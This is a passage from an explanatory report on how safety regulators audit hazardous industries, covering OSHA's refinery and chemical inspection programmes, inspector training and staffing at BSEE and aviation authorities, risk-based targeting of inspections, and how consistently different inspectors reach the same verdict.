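OSHA's samples of five relief devices and five training records were therefore likely to catch widespread neglect but also likely to miss occasional lapses. That may be reasonable in an audit of a management system, where the aim is to learn whether the system generally works. It is less reassuring for relief valves, because a single bad one can destroy a vessel. Even if all 20 records in a sample are sound, an inspector can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a defect rate above about 14 per cent.

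The odds of finding a defective record are slightly better in a small population. If a plant has 100 records and five are defective, a sample of 20 will include at least one of the five about 68 per cent of the time.

This arithmetic doesn't hold if the company picks the sample. Suppose 50 of a plant's 1,000 records are defective and the manager knows which ones. The manager could hand over the other 950, and the inspector could read them all without finding a defect. Even an honest manager will tend to offer files that are complete and easy to find. A larger sample doesn't fix this, because the formula depends on every record having the same chance of selection.

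Random selection from a company's list has a similar weakness, since the inspector can't draw an item that isn't on it. The problem is worst for changes to the plant. Marshall reports citations for 47 changes to operating procedures and 58 changes to alarm settings that companies had made without any review. An auditor who sampled from a list of completed change reviews would have found none of these, however large the sample. OSHA's inspectors also asked for three years of work orders, so they could look for changes that weren't on such a list. An inspector can pick a work order that mentions a new pump and ask to see the review. The inspector can also choose a relief valve while walking round the unit and check that it appears on the company's list.

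### What the programmes cost and what they found

According to Marshall, a refinery inspection took about 1,000 hours of OSHA's time, compared with 25 for an average OSHA inspection. That is roughly six weeks' work for a team of four. When the refinery programme began, the trade publication Reliable Plant reported that OSHA would carry out 81 inspections in two years, which would take about 81,000 hours at that rate. The programme lasted four years. OSHA designed its chemical programme to be less thorough so that it could visit more plants.

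The average refinery inspection produced 11.2 citations and $76,821 in penalties. By November 2011, 173 inspections in the chemical programme had led to citations. These averaged 8.4 citations and $31,587 in proposed penalties, figures that exclude inspections without citations. OSHA's process safety inspections before 2007 had averaged 2.3 citations and $2,950 in penalties. The new lists probably account for part of the increase, but better training and the large number of hours spent may also have contributed. Refinery inspections took about 90 hours of staff time per citation.

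In both programmes, five parts of the rule accounted for about four-fifths of the process safety citations:

| Part of the rule | Refineries | Chemical plants | Examples from Marshall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance of equipment ("mechanical integrity") | 19.5% | 23.2% | Pipe walls thinner than the limit for replacement; relief valves past their inspection date |
| Process safety information | 17.4% | 20.9% | Inaccurate piping diagrams; undersized relief valves |
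| Operating procedures | 17.1% | 14.0% | No emergency procedure for a flare system |
| Hazard analysis | 16.5% | 15.8% | 23 recommendations from 1996 still open |
| Management of change | 9.0% | 5.5% | Seven heat exchangers added to a unit without a review |

Marshall acknowledges that the citations reflect the emphasis of the questions, so these percentages don't show which parts of the rule companies find hardest. Inspectors could also cite any hazard in plain view, even if their lists of questions didn't cover it, and about 40 per cent of the proposed violations in the chemical programme fell under other safety rules, such as those on locking machinery off during repairs.

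### Findings and penalties

An inspector starts a finding when the answer to a question on the list is "no." To support a citation, the inspector must also establish that a hazard exists, an OSHA standard applies, the employer knew of the hazard, and employees were exposed to it. If the employer says it meets the requirement by some other means, it must demonstrate this. If inspectors find many deficiencies, they can extend the inspection to other units after consulting the local director.

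The missing seal could lead to several findings, because the employer failed to control the valve and to carry out its own procedure. OSHA tells inspectors to consider citing every provision that applies, so that the employer has to fix the procedure as well as the valve.

Other regulators have milder categories. O'Duffy and colleagues explain that Ireland's rail regulator has a category below non-compliance, called "action required", which an auditor can record for an isolated error or something that could become a breach. The auditor still has to judge which category applies. One missing seal among 200 might be recorded as an "action required", but 40 missing seals would be hard to describe as an isolated error.

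### Corrective action and follow-up

After a finding, the company has to fix the problem. A corrective action plan states how it will do so, who is responsible and when it will be done. For the missing seal, a weak plan would read "replace seal, maintenance supervisor, Friday". A better plan would add that the shift leader will hold spare seals, that contractors will complete training in the procedure by the end of the month, and that an engineer will compare the log with the valves every quarter and keep the results. The inspector can check each of these actions later.

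Regulators have often accepted fixes that don't address the cause of a violation. According to the National Academies, offshore regulators long recorded violations without asking what had caused them or how the operator could prevent more. A company regulated this way can put a lot of effort into fixing the same small faults repeatedly.

Many companies don't finish carrying out their own plans. Marshall says that refineries were not resolving the recommendations of their own hazard analyses and audits "at a rate expected of large, sophisticated employers". Some had commissioned repeated studies of whether their control rooms would survive an explosion but had not acted on the results. An auditor who finds a recommendation marked "closed" should therefore ask what the company physically changed, and go and look at it.

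In the chemical programme, inspectors must review the previous six years of citations under the process safety rule and check whether each hazard still exists, unless they already did so on a follow-up visit. If a hazard remains, they can issue a notice for failure to correct it. This check takes less work than a new audit, and it removes much of the benefit of promising a repair and not making it. Australia's rail regulator, ONRSR, also uses inspections to confirm that operators have carried out the safety actions they promised.

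### What the timing of a visit can reveal

An announced audit gives a company time to gather its records and make sure the right engineers are on site. It suits questions about design and planning, which an inspector can't answer just by looking at equipment. Notice may also prompt the company to make repairs before the inspector arrives, which improves safety but makes the plant look better managed than it usually is. The National Academies warn that announced inspections may give a less accurate picture of a company.

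An unannounced visit is better for seeing everyday practice. The inspector might find welders working without a permit, or an operator using an out-of-date procedure. But in an inspection that takes weeks, the company can tidy up after the first morning, so the inspector has reason to check first whatever is easiest to change. Advance notice matters less for records, because a company can't easily produce three years of genuine test results in a week. Keeping the questions secret preserves some of the surprise after the inspectors arrive, since the company doesn't know what they will ask next.

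Regulators also have to divide their time between periodic audits and audits prompted by an event. ONRSR schedules some inspections in its work programme and begins others after an incident, a report from the public or notice of a change to a railway. OSHA also does both, and a complaint about process safety at a chemical plant can lead to an inspection under the emphasis programme.

After an incident, an inspector can work back from a known failure. If the vessel in the invented refinery had burst, investigators would soon have found the closed valve and could have asked why the hazard analysis, the seal procedure, the monthly log and the company's audit had all failed to prevent it. Few routine audits examine one hazard so closely. But investigators arrive after the harm and concentrate on the kind of failure that has just happened. A periodic audit can find the unsealed valve before the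 vessel bursts. It can also reach plants where nobody has complained, including those where workers are afraid to.

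## How are inspectors trained, and are there enough of them?

An inspector needs technical knowledge to notice that a valve has no seal. The inspector also needs to understand how a company assigns work, checks it and handles bad news, in order to work out why the seal was missing when a supervisor's log had a tick for every month. Engineers don't necessarily learn this before they become inspectors, so regulators have to teach it and have enough inspectors to apply it.

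### What an inspector of management systems has to be able to do

Aviation authorities have described the skills inspectors need in unusual detail. SM ICG lists nine competencies for inspectors who evaluate safety management systems, based on ICAO's list for aviation safety inspectors in general. Seven, including ethics, communication and technical expertise, are the same for every inspector. SM ICG adapted the other two, systems thinking and risk management, and believes they require special training.

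Systems thinking means working out how the parts of a company's management affect one another and the safety of the whole. Risk management, as an inspector's skill, means taking account of a company's business, risks and resources when overseeing it. SM ICG divides the two competencies into 20 "observable behaviours", things an assessor can watch an inspector do. The table applies five of these behaviours to Flyslow Aviation and its tool room.

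| Competency | Observable behaviour | What the inspector might do at Flyslow |
|---|---|---|
| Systems thinking | Determine whether a deficiency comes from a single failure or a systemic one | After finding one expired wrench, check the other tools issued that month |
| Systems thinking | Determine whether the system fits the size and complexity of the company | Question a procedure that needs six department heads in a company with three managers |
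| Risk management | Evaluate whether the company's risk assessments are appropriate | Notice that the manager rated the likelihood of issuing a bad tool, not of an accident |
| Risk management | Identify whether strategic decisions take account of risk assessments | Ask the accountable executive what the managers knew about tool errors when they froze hiring |
| Risk management | Ensure that the company carries out its remedies | Return three months later and count the expired tools |

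An equipment inspector only has to find the wrench and record it. To assess the rest of the table, an inspector has to talk to people of very different rank and form opinions that the company may dispute.

Inspectors of management systems also see material that equipment inspectors rarely need, such as confidential reports in which employees admit mistakes. SM ICG's training covers what inspectors may do with these reports. If a regulator penalises a company for something its staff reported, the staff may stop reporting, and the company would lose one of its best sources of warnings. Inspectors therefore sometimes have to consider whether punishing a reported violation would make the operation less safe.

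Some of the behaviours on SM ICG's list are hard to observe. For example, an inspector "recognizes the role of human and organisational factors" mostly in their head. ICAO's definition allows for behaviours that nobody can measure, and SM ICG's list sets no standard of performance for any of the behaviours on it.

### How aviation authorities train and test their inspectors

SM ICG's training is for people who are already inspectors. An earlier version, the *Training Program Outline for Inspector SMS Competency* (2017), required them to start with experience of regulatory surveillance and the ability to write detailed technical reports, handle conflict, deal with senior managers and recognise their own biases.

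The 2024 outline has 30 learning objectives in four parts, which trainees take in order:

- Concepts (six objectives): what a management system is, how different systems and companies affect one another, human error, and safety culture.
- Law (four): international standards, national rules, and the difference between prescriptive and performance-based requirements.
- Components (14): how to evaluate a company's policy, risk management, assurance and promotion.
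- Evaluation (six): how to plan an assessment, gather evidence, identify systemic deficiencies and judge effectiveness.

In the last part, trainees learn to check sources against each other and to look beyond how a company presents itself in its manuals. They also learn to distinguish "simple compliance" (whether the company complies) from "effective compliance" (which includes how it complies and whether it will keep doing so). SM ICG leaves the lesson plans to each authority and does not fix the length of the course.

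Trainees practise under supervision during a real evaluation. Under SM ICG's *Guide to the Safety Management System Inspector Competency Assessment Tool* (2024), an experienced inspector takes the trainee to an airline or another company and fills in two forms, one about the company and one about the trainee. For each subject they examine, such as hazard identification, the inspector notes which of the trainee's expected behaviours were unsatisfactory and which there was no chance to see. A spreadsheet then calculates how often the trainee performed each behaviour satisfactorily and converts the result into a rating from 1 to 5.

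To pass, the trainee needs an overall rating of at least 2, which SM ICG describes as borderline, in both systems thinking and risk management. The trainee must also have ratings of 2 or below on no more than two of the 12 behaviours in systems thinking and one of the eight in risk management. This second condition is harder to meet, because a trainee who meets it will almost always average above 2. Trainees can pass with a few weaknesses, provided that the authority arranges further training or observation to address them. SM ICG allows this because authorities are short of staff.

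A new inspector may need several of these sessions, with more responsibility each time, while one may be enough to recheck an experienced inspector. The method's advantage is that trainees face real managers and real records. Its weakness is that nobody knows the right answer in advance, so trainees are judged against the trainer's opinion of the company. Papua New Guinea's regulator, CASA PNG, adopted the same steps in July 2026 in its *SMS Inspector Competency Evaluation Tool* (2026).

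### How US offshore inspectors qualify

The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which regulates oil and gas operations in US federal waters, puts more emphasis on courses. The National Academies' *Role of the Regulator in Overseeing Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* (2021) describes four levels of inspector, each with its own coursework and on-the-job training. Recruits start at Level 1 and specialise in either wells or production. They have two years to reach Level 2, which requires eight core courses and three more in their specialism. After that, inspectors must take 10 days of courses a year.

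In their daily work, inspectors go round a platform with a list of questions, mostly about equipment. A "no" can lead to a warning or an order to shut down a component or the whole facility. Since the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, BSEE has also required operators to have a safety management system with 17 elements. But the course on those systems is one of several specialised courses that inspectors take at no fixed point in their training, so an inspector could reach Level 2 without it.

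By 2019, almost 90 per cent of BSEE's inspectors had reached Level 3 or 4, but the consultants Booz Allen Hamilton had told the agency in 2018 that certification often depended on a supervisor's discretion and lacked standardisation and rigour. BSEE also waived courses for some recruits with similar training from earlier jobs, apparently without a consistent rule. It did not regularly recertify inspectors, so those who kept attending courses never had to show that they still had the skills. Inspectors asked for better on-the-job training and more advanced courses.

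SM ICG specifies what an inspector should be able to do and how to test it, but not how much training that requires. BSEE specified the training in some detail but was much vaguer about testing.

For its refinery inspections, OSHA put inspectors with different levels of skill on the same team. It distinguished team leaders from members at three levels, the lowest being for inspectors with less training. This lets a regulator use a few specialists to direct a larger team, but the junior members may not recognise an important answer when they conduct interviews.

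### Recruiting inspectors and keeping them

The people who best understand refineries or drilling rigs can usually earn more working on them than inspecting them. BSEE introduced special pay rates for inspectors and engineers because of this gap. It still had considerable turnover in the decade after Deepwater Horizon, and by 2019 a clear majority of its roughly 120 inspectors had inspected for the agency for less than 10 years. Most posts were filled, however. In October 2019, its Gulf of Mexico districts had 93 inspectors and four vacancies.

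A regulator can fill its posts and still be short of experienced inspectors. If an inspector takes two years to reach Level 2 and leaves after four, the regulator has had a trainee for half that time. Training replacements also takes experienced inspectors away from their own audits.

BSEE's inspectors had an average age of about 45, but most were fairly new to the agency, so many must have had earlier careers. The waivers for previous training suggest that some of those careers were in related work. Recruits from the industry know where operators cut corners, and a manager will find it hard to mislead someone who used to do the same job. But they may also regard the industry's habits as normal, have friends at the company they are auditing, or hope to go back to it. ICAO's list of competencies for inspectors includes identifying and mitigating conflicts of interest. The obvious way to mitigate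 them is to keep inspectors away from their former employers, but this is difficult in a small team if only one person understands the process.

### How many audits a workforce can carry out

The interval between audits depends on four numbers. If a regulator has N sites and each audit takes H hours of staff time, and if it has I inspectors who can each spend h hours a year on audits, the interval in years is:

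T = (N × H) / (I × h)

In 2019, BSEE's 120 inspectors carried out 1,391 inspections of well operations and 3,856 of production, or 5,247 altogether. If each inspector worked 220 eight-hour days a year and spent 10 of them on courses, that left 1,680 hours each, or about 200,000 in total. Even if inspectors did nothing else, they had about 38 hours of staff time for each inspection. BSEE sends teams of two to four people, so each member of a team of three had less than 13 hours for preparation, the flight, the inspection and the report.

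The true figure was probably lower. BSEE also recorded nearly 18,000 other inspections in 2019, including those of pipelines, meters and pollution controls. It carries out some of these for other agencies. Inspectors can presumably do several in one trip, but each takes some time.

If BSEE audited safety management as thoroughly as OSHA did in refineries, at 1,000 hours per audit, its inspectors could complete about 200 audits a year if they did no other work. Auditing a thousand facilities would take them five years. But the law requires BSEE to inspect every facility each year. If inspectors could spare a tenth of their hours for audits, a thousand facilities would take 50 years. Many platforms are simpler than a refinery, and at 250 hours per audit the time would fall to about 12 years. BSEE instead requires operators to have an accredited outside firm audit their systems every three years,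 and its staff attend some of those audits.

Hiring more inspectors would shorten the interval between inspections, but salaries were the smaller part of BSEE's costs. In 2019, it budgeted about $14 million for inspectors' labour and $34 million for helicopters and other transport. A regulator whose sites are all in one city could spend a much larger share of its budget on inspectors.

Regulators on land can also go years between inspections of the same site. Oregon's workplace safety agency has typically aimed for about 10 process safety inspections a year, according to NASP's *What to Expect from an OSHA PSM Investigation*, an interview published by a trade association. At that rate, inspecting 100 chemical plants once each would take ten years. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) reports that OSHA and its state partners have jurisdiction over about 8 million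 workplaces of all kinds and can visit less than 1 per cent of them a year. If they chose sites at random, the average workplace would be visited less than once a century.

### Choosing sites by risk

Most regulators rank sites by risk so that they can inspect the more dangerous ones more often. OSHA did this from 1999 to 2014 through its Site-Specific Targeting programme. Each year, it surveyed between 60,000 and 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries about their injuries. It put the about 3,500 workplaces with the highest injury rates on a primary inspection list and the next 7,000 on a secondary one. If a local office couldn't inspect its whole list, it entered the number it could inspect, and software chose that many workplaces at random.

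Because OSHA chose workplaces by this lottery, economists could measure the effect of an inspection by comparing the workplaces it chose with those it didn't. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries (those that keep the worker away from work) over the next five years, a reduction of 9 per cent.

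They then asked whether OSHA had sent its inspectors to the right places. They used machine learning to build two models from the lists for 2001 to 2010. One predicted how many serious injuries a workplace would have if nobody inspected it. The other, called a causal forest, estimated how many of those injuries an inspection would prevent. Both used information such as the workplace's injury history, size, industry, location, previous inspections and a credit score for how promptly it paid its bills.

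With the same number of inspections, OSHA could have averted up to twice as many injuries by visiting the workplaces where the estimated benefit was greatest. It could have done nearly as well by visiting those with the most predicted injuries. In The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, the same three economists estimate the gain at up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over the decade, worth up to $850 million.

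OSHA's own ranking had two weaknesses. It relied on old data, with the 2008 list using injury rates from 2006, and a high rate could have reflected one unlucky year. It also ranked workplaces by injuries per 100 workers, while the models predicted the number of injuries. A large warehouse with a moderate rate may have many more injuries to prevent than a small workshop with a high one. Part of the gain may therefore come from visiting bigger sites, which probably also take longer to inspect.

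The benefits were similar when Johnson and colleagues built the models only from the lists for 2001 to 2006 and applied them to the next four years, so the models didn't depend on hindsight. Choosing workplaces by predicted injuries averted about 1.0 serious injury per workplace per year, and choosing by estimated benefit averted about 0.7. A regulator could reasonably start by predicting injuries, which is the simpler method.

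The size of the effect is less certain. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a review by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports the main analysis, for which the researchers had published a plan in advance. Each inspection led to 0.8 fewer injuries over four years, a 4 per cent reduction that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). This lower estimate is conservative, because within three years OSHA also inspected 24 per cent of the workplaces that had lost the lottery, which made the two groups more alike. All the injury figures came from employers, who might report fewer injuries after an inspection to avoid another one.

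Even the lower estimate makes inspections look worthwhile, if the effect is real. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, and Johnson and colleagues estimate that a serious injury costs society about $53,500. Preventing 0.8 injuries is therefore worth about $43,000, before subtracting what the employer spends on improvements.

These results concern common injuries, and the models were trained on thousands of them. The method would be harder to use for the accidents that safety management systems are mainly meant to prevent, such as refinery explosions, because these are too rare to provide enough examples. A regulator has to rank refineries by indirect signs such as overdue maintenance, small leaks or past findings, and it may not learn for decades whether these predict a disaster. Ranking also helps only if there are many sites to choose from, so it would be of little use to a regulator that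 oversees a dozen AI developers.

Some regulators also treat a poor record at one plant as a warning about the owner's other plants, because they are likely to share managers and habits. The threat of visits to those plants gives the owner a reason to fix problems across the whole company.

However a regulator targets inspections, sites that rank low get fewer visits. From 2001 to 2010, in the states where OSHA enforces the law itself, it assigned inspections to about 61 per cent of entries on the primary list and 13 per cent of those on the secondary one. If companies can work out that they are unlikely to be inspected, they have less reason to be careful. Keeping some inspections random preserves a little of the deterrent and helps the regulator check its ranking.

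### Fees, narrower audits and permanent inspectors

A regulator can also charge the companies it inspects. BSEE's safety and environmental budget was about $188 million in 2020. Over the previous three years, inspection fees, other charges and part of the rent that companies pay for offshore leases had brought in an average of $69 million a year, equal to more than a third of that budget. Fees can pay for inspectors whom a legislature would not fund, and they put the cost on the industry that creates the risk.

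The drawback is that the regulator's income then depends on how well the industry is doing. The number of platforms and drilling rigs in US waters fell during the 2010s, but BSEE's staff on the Pacific coast say that older platforms take longer to inspect. If fees rise with the length of an audit, companies also have a reason to complain about thorough audits. A regulator that depends on companies' payments may also be slow to shut them down.

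Checking less on each visit saves inspectors time. In the Gulf of Mexico, BSEE's inspectors sometimes test only a percentage of the safety devices on a platform, and can test more if one fails. On the Pacific coast, where there are far fewer platforms, they test every device twice a year. Sampling works well when faults are common, but a small sample will often miss occasional faults, and the inspectors then have no reason to test more.

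A narrower audit of a management system gives the auditor less chance to check whether the company is dealing with the hazards it has documented. An auditor with two days might examine only the hazard analysis, find it in good order and miss that nobody had acted on it.

At the other extreme, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors permanently at nuclear power plants, normally at least two to a site. They can watch a night shift, attend a planning meeting or see how managers react to a fault on the day it appears, while a visiting auditor has to reconstruct such events from records. At 1,680 hours each, two residents spend about 3,400 hours a year at one plant, more than three times the hours OSHA spends on a refinery inspection. At two inspectors per platform, BSEE's entire inspection force would cover 60 platforms.

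Resident inspectors may also come to see the plant's problems as its staff do, or hesitate to accuse people they meet every day. The commission therefore limits how long an inspector can stay at one plant, but with each move it loses some of the local knowledge the inspector was placed there to gain. Staff may also begin to rely on the inspector to catch their mistakes. BSEE's Pacific office has described its inspectors as "another risk barrier", which may be realistic, but a company that counts on the regulator's checks has less reason to do its own.

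## Do different inspectors reach the same verdict?

One inspector may record a finding that an equally well-trained colleague would leave out. If this happens often, a company's result depends partly on whom the regulator sends, and two companies may get different results only because different inspectors assessed them. Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which different assessors reach the same judgement when given the same evidence. Researchers have measured it in restaurant inspections and, on a much smaller scale, in audits of safety management.

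### Why raw agreement misleads

Suppose two auditors separately assess the same company against 100 criteria:

| | Second auditor passes | Second auditor fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First auditor passes | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| First auditor fails | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

They agree on 85 criteria, which sounds good. But both auditors pass nearly everything, so they would agree on most criteria even if each chose the failures at random. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, removes the agreement expected by chance:

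κ = (pₒ − p꜀) / (1 − p꜀)

Here pₒ is the share of criteria on which the auditors agree, and p꜀ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The calculation goes like this:

1. Observed agreement is (80 + 5) / 100 = 0.85.
2. The chance that both pass a criterion is 0.88 × 0.87 = 0.7656.
3. The chance that both fail it is 0.12 × 0.13 = 0.0156.
4. Expected agreement is therefore 0.7656 + 0.0156 = 0.7812.
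5. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.7812) / (1 − 0.7812) = 0.0688 / 0.2188, or about 0.31.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. On a widely used scale, values from 0.21 to 0.40 count as "fair", from 0.41 to 0.60 as "moderate" and from 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial". At least one auditor failed the company on 20 criteria, but both failed it on only five, so whether it failed the other 15 depended on which auditor came.

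Kappa also depends on how common failures are. If the auditors had both passed 45 criteria, both failed 40 and split on the same 15, they would still have agreed on 85 per cent, but kappa would be about 0.70. A low kappa at a company that meets nearly every criterion may therefore reflect the small number of failures as well as careless auditing. The full table is a safer guide than the agreement rate or kappa alone.

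Ordinary kappa counts every disagreement equally, which is too crude for a scale with several grades, such as the one from Present to Effective. Weighted kappa counts larger disagreements more heavily, usually by squaring the distance between the grades. A disagreement of three grades then counts nine times as much as a disagreement of one grade.

### Testing audits of safety management

In *Safety management systems*, Kuusisto (2000) used weighted kappa to test an American audit method from 1970, which he updated for the study. The method covers 30 activities, such as emergency planning and accident investigation. The auditor uses written criteria to rate each activity as poor, fair, good or excellent.

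At six companies in Kentucky, Kuusisto interviewed managers for about three hours, walked round the plant and rated the company's safety activities. The managers then rated the same activities. Agreement between his ratings and theirs, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from −0.03 to 0.47 and was 0.21 or lower at five of the six companies.

The largest company had 2,900 employees, and Kuusisto saw only part of its plant. He rated its investigation of near-accidents as good because its written instructions required it, but the company's own evaluator rated it as poor. Kuusisto suggests that staff may not have followed the instructions, something a visitor with three hours could easily miss.

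Another company's evaluator gave all 30 activities the top grade, and Kuusisto gave 24 of them the same grade. They agreed on 80 per cent of the ratings, but kappa was zero because the evaluator's grades never varied. Uniform grades provide no evidence that a rater can tell good practice from bad.

Kuusisto then visited three companies in Finland with groups of six or seven students of safety engineering. The students made their own ratings from the same information he had. Agreement was much better this time, with weighted kappa ranging from 0.36 to 0.83. But the students shared his evidence, his national background and some of his training, and he knew the safety laws better than he had in Kentucky. The study can't separate these explanations. None of the raters was a regulator's inspector, so the figures are only a rough guide to how far inspectors would agree.

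He also designed a new audit method and tried it on a manufacturer of metal products. Weighted kappa between him and four of the company's staff ranged from 0.06 to 0.36. He then merged overlapping activities, rewrote the guidance on what to consider, and tested the method again at a plastics company, where kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.58. The new guidance may have helped, but the second trial also involved different people and a different company.

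Kuusisto and the metal company's personnel manager gave the company similar total scores, 55 and 59, but kappa between them was only 0.08 because they had found different weaknesses. A regulator that checked consistency by comparing total scores would have concluded that they agreed.

### A randomised trial with food inspectors

The strongest evidence comes from restaurant inspections. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) reports a trial in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle. The county randomly assigned half of its food inspectors to peer review. For 16 weeks, these inspectors spent one day a week with a randomly chosen colleague. They took turns conducting inspections, and each scored the violations independently.

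*Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019) reports that the two inspectors recorded major items differently in 60 per cent of these joint inspections. Both saw the same kitchen at the same time, so changes in the restaurant cannot explain the differences. Sometimes they disagreed about how large a risk was, and sometimes they agreed about the risk but applied the health code differently. The federal model code runs to nearly 800 pages. One inspector quoted in the Yale Journal on Regulation said it was a "wake-up call" to compare assessments with colleagues.

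The 60 per cent figure is for whole inspections, not individual items. Suppose an inspection covers 20 major items and two inspectors agree on each one 95.5 per cent of the time. If disagreements on different items are independent, the inspectors will still differ on at least one item in about 60 per cent of inspections. The high agreement rate is reassuring about any single item, but less so for a restaurant whose rating depends on the total.

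Ho measured the effect of peer review using more than 28,000 inspections that members of both groups had carried out independently. Peer review increased recorded violations by 17 to 19 per cent. In an interview with Stanford Lawyer, Ho and Elias attribute the increase to inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite violations, so the gap between strict and lenient inspectors narrowed. But substantial differences remained.

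The county also used the joint visits to identify common violations that inspectors scored inconsistently. It wrote standards for these and trained inspectors to apply them. Clearer guidance may therefore have contributed to the improvement, along with working in pairs.

If two inspectors make joint visits one day in five, and together do one inspector's work on that day, they complete about a tenth fewer inspections between them. After the trial, King County extended peer review to all its food inspectors but reduced it to monthly or bimonthly, which takes much less time.

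### How the order of visits changes the result

The same inspector may also be stricter at some times than at others. In *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel (2020) studied whether inspectors' schedules affected the results of food safety inspections. Their data covered 5,328 first inspections of the day and 3,618 second ones, according to their supplement.

Ibanez and Toffel found that inspectors recorded fewer violations as they spent more of the day inspecting, and fewer again when a visit was likely to make them finish late. An earlier draft, *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (2017), put the decline at 3.15 per cent for each successive visit and 5.07 per cent for a visit that might prolong the working day. At that rate, an inspector would record about 9 per cent fewer violations at a restaurant on the fourth visit of the day than on the first. The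 draft suggests that this wasn't because inspectors left cleaner restaurants until later.

In the draft, each additional violation at one restaurant also led the inspector to record 1.51 per cent more violations at the next, an unrelated business. Ibanez and Toffel think that a bad kitchen changes what inspectors expect to find elsewhere. They found that inspectors reacted more strongly when the previous restaurant had got worse since its last inspection than when it had improved.

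The published paper estimates that inspectors would detect 11 per cent more violations if the influence of the previous restaurant doubled and the effects of the daily schedule disappeared. Inspectors still wouldn't be fully consistent, because a restaurant's result would depend even more on which business the inspector had visited before it. For consistency alone, the obvious step is to shorten the day's list or vary its order, so that the same restaurants don't always come last.

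### Comparing regions

A regulator can't tell how consistent its inspectors are just by counting their findings. One regional office may record more findings than another because its inspectors are stricter, or because it oversees older or worse-run plants. In 2013, the US Government Accountability Office analysed regional differences in nuclear inspection findings. Nuclear plants are especially hard to compare because there are few of them and they differ in age and design. In 2019, Ho and Elias listed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among agencies that struggle with consistency. To distinguish strict inspectors from bad plants, a regulator needs either different inspectors to assess the same plant or enough plants to assign inspectors to them at random.

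Checking whether inspectors reach the same verdict requires records of how they reached their conclusions. In 2021, Canada's House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts reported that Transport Canada's regional offices assessed risk inconsistently despite guidance from the department. Staff also did not consistently follow the department's documentation standards, which made it hard to tell whether they had assessed railways' safety management systems uniformly.

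### Causes of disagreement and their remedies

Inspectors disagree for several reasons, and each calls for a different remedy. The examples below use the invented refinery where an isolation valve must have a seal to keep it open.

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Vague criteria | One inspector accepts a plastic tie as a seal and another insists on a steel cable | Written guidance on borderline cases |
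| Different evidence | One inspector reads the monthly log and another talks to the night shift | Joint visits, and a minimum list of people and records to consult |
| Different severity ratings | Both find the seal missing, but one calls it an isolated error and the other a breach | Calibration exercises and review panels |
| Local relations | An inspector who has known the manager for years accepts a promise to replace the seal | Rotation |

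The best evidence is for joint visits, from the King County trial. But both inspectors saw the same kitchen, so the trial mainly tested how they interpreted and scored what they saw. In an audit of a management system, two inspectors might interview different people and never discover that they had heard different accounts. An audit that takes 1,000 hours is also too expensive to duplicate often. A regulator could instead have two inspectors work separately on a small part of the audit, such as one hazard, and then compare both their evidence and their verdicts.

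Inspectors can agree because they rely on the same limited evidence. The 2013 Finnish thesis *Yrityksen turvallisuuden hallintamenettelyt työturvallisuustason mittarina* compared the results of Halmeri, a method inspectors use to rate safety management, with a staff survey. The Halmeri ratings matched the views of managers and supervisors more closely than those of other employees. Two inspectors who talk mainly to managers may reach the same favourable verdict without hearing about problems other employees could describe, such as spare seals being kept in a locked office.

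The evidence for written guidance is weaker. The improvement between the two versions of Kuusisto's method is encouraging but comes from only two companies. Transport Canada's guidance did not prevent inconsistency between its offices. Guidance may work better once inspectors have found out where they disagree, as they did in King County.

Regulators can check whether their inspectors agree more cheaply through a calibration exercise, in which inspectors grade the same case separately and then compare their answers. Kuusisto and the Finnish students in effect did this when they rated the same companies. At the smallest company, he and all six students gave the lowest grade for emergency planning, because the company had no plan. For the storage of flammable materials, the students' grades ran from the lowest to the highest. A regulator that saw this pattern among its inspectors would know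 to rewrite the storage criterion first. Kuusisto did not test whether such an exercise makes later audits more consistent.

Reviewers in the office can compare how severely different inspectors rate similar failures. At Ireland's rail regulator, a second auditor checks the work of staff and contractors, whose competence varies. O'Duffy and colleagues do not measure the effect of this review. A reviewer can ask for better evidence or a different category, but can't add a problem that the first auditor missed or chose not to record.

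The case for rotating inspectors is less direct. Ibanez and Toffel summarise earlier research, including a 2016 study by Short, Toffel and Hugill. They report that an inspector's tenure, training, gender and previous contact with a site all affect how readily the inspector reports violations. If previous contact matters, changing the inspector should change some verdicts. Rotation also means that several inspectors see each site over the years, so one unusually lenient inspector has less influence on its record. However, a new inspector takes time to learn how the site works and could miss things the previous one would have spotted.

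King County also adjusts statistically for disagreement between inspectors. It bases each restaurant's rating on the average number of critical violations at its last four routine inspections, and compares restaurants only with others in the same postal area. Since the county assigns inspectors mainly by area, this partly cancels out the difference between strict and lenient ones. But if the restaurants in one area really were worse, the adjustment would hide that too. The method suits a regulator with 11,000 businesses to compare, but a regulator of a few refineries or AI developers has too few results to average.

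### How far should regulators standardise?

When King County asked its staff why consistency mattered, they mentioned fairness between businesses and between inspectors, according to a presentation published by the US Association of Food and Drug Officials (AFDO, 2020). They also said that businesses would know what to expect and would do less to game the system. Consistent verdicts are easier to defend when challenged, because a company can reasonably complain if the regulator punishes it for a practice that another inspector accepted at a neighboring plant.

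Standardisation can also push inspectors towards whatever is easiest to score. Two inspectors will nearly always agree on whether an emergency plan exists, but may disagree about whether it would work. If a regulator judged its criteria only by how well inspectors agreed on them, it would keep the question about whether the plan exists and drop the one about whether it would work. Kappa would rise, but inspectors would learn less about safety from the audits.

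Fixed criteria also become outdated. Kuusisto found that nearly all the companies scored well on controlling industrial hazards, and thought this might be because the criteria, first written in 1970, had become easy to meet. He also noticed that the method favoured particular safety activities, even though a company might achieve the same result in another way. This is a serious drawback under management-based regulation. An experienced auditor with more freedom might judge such a company better, but other auditors would be less likely to reach the same conclusion.

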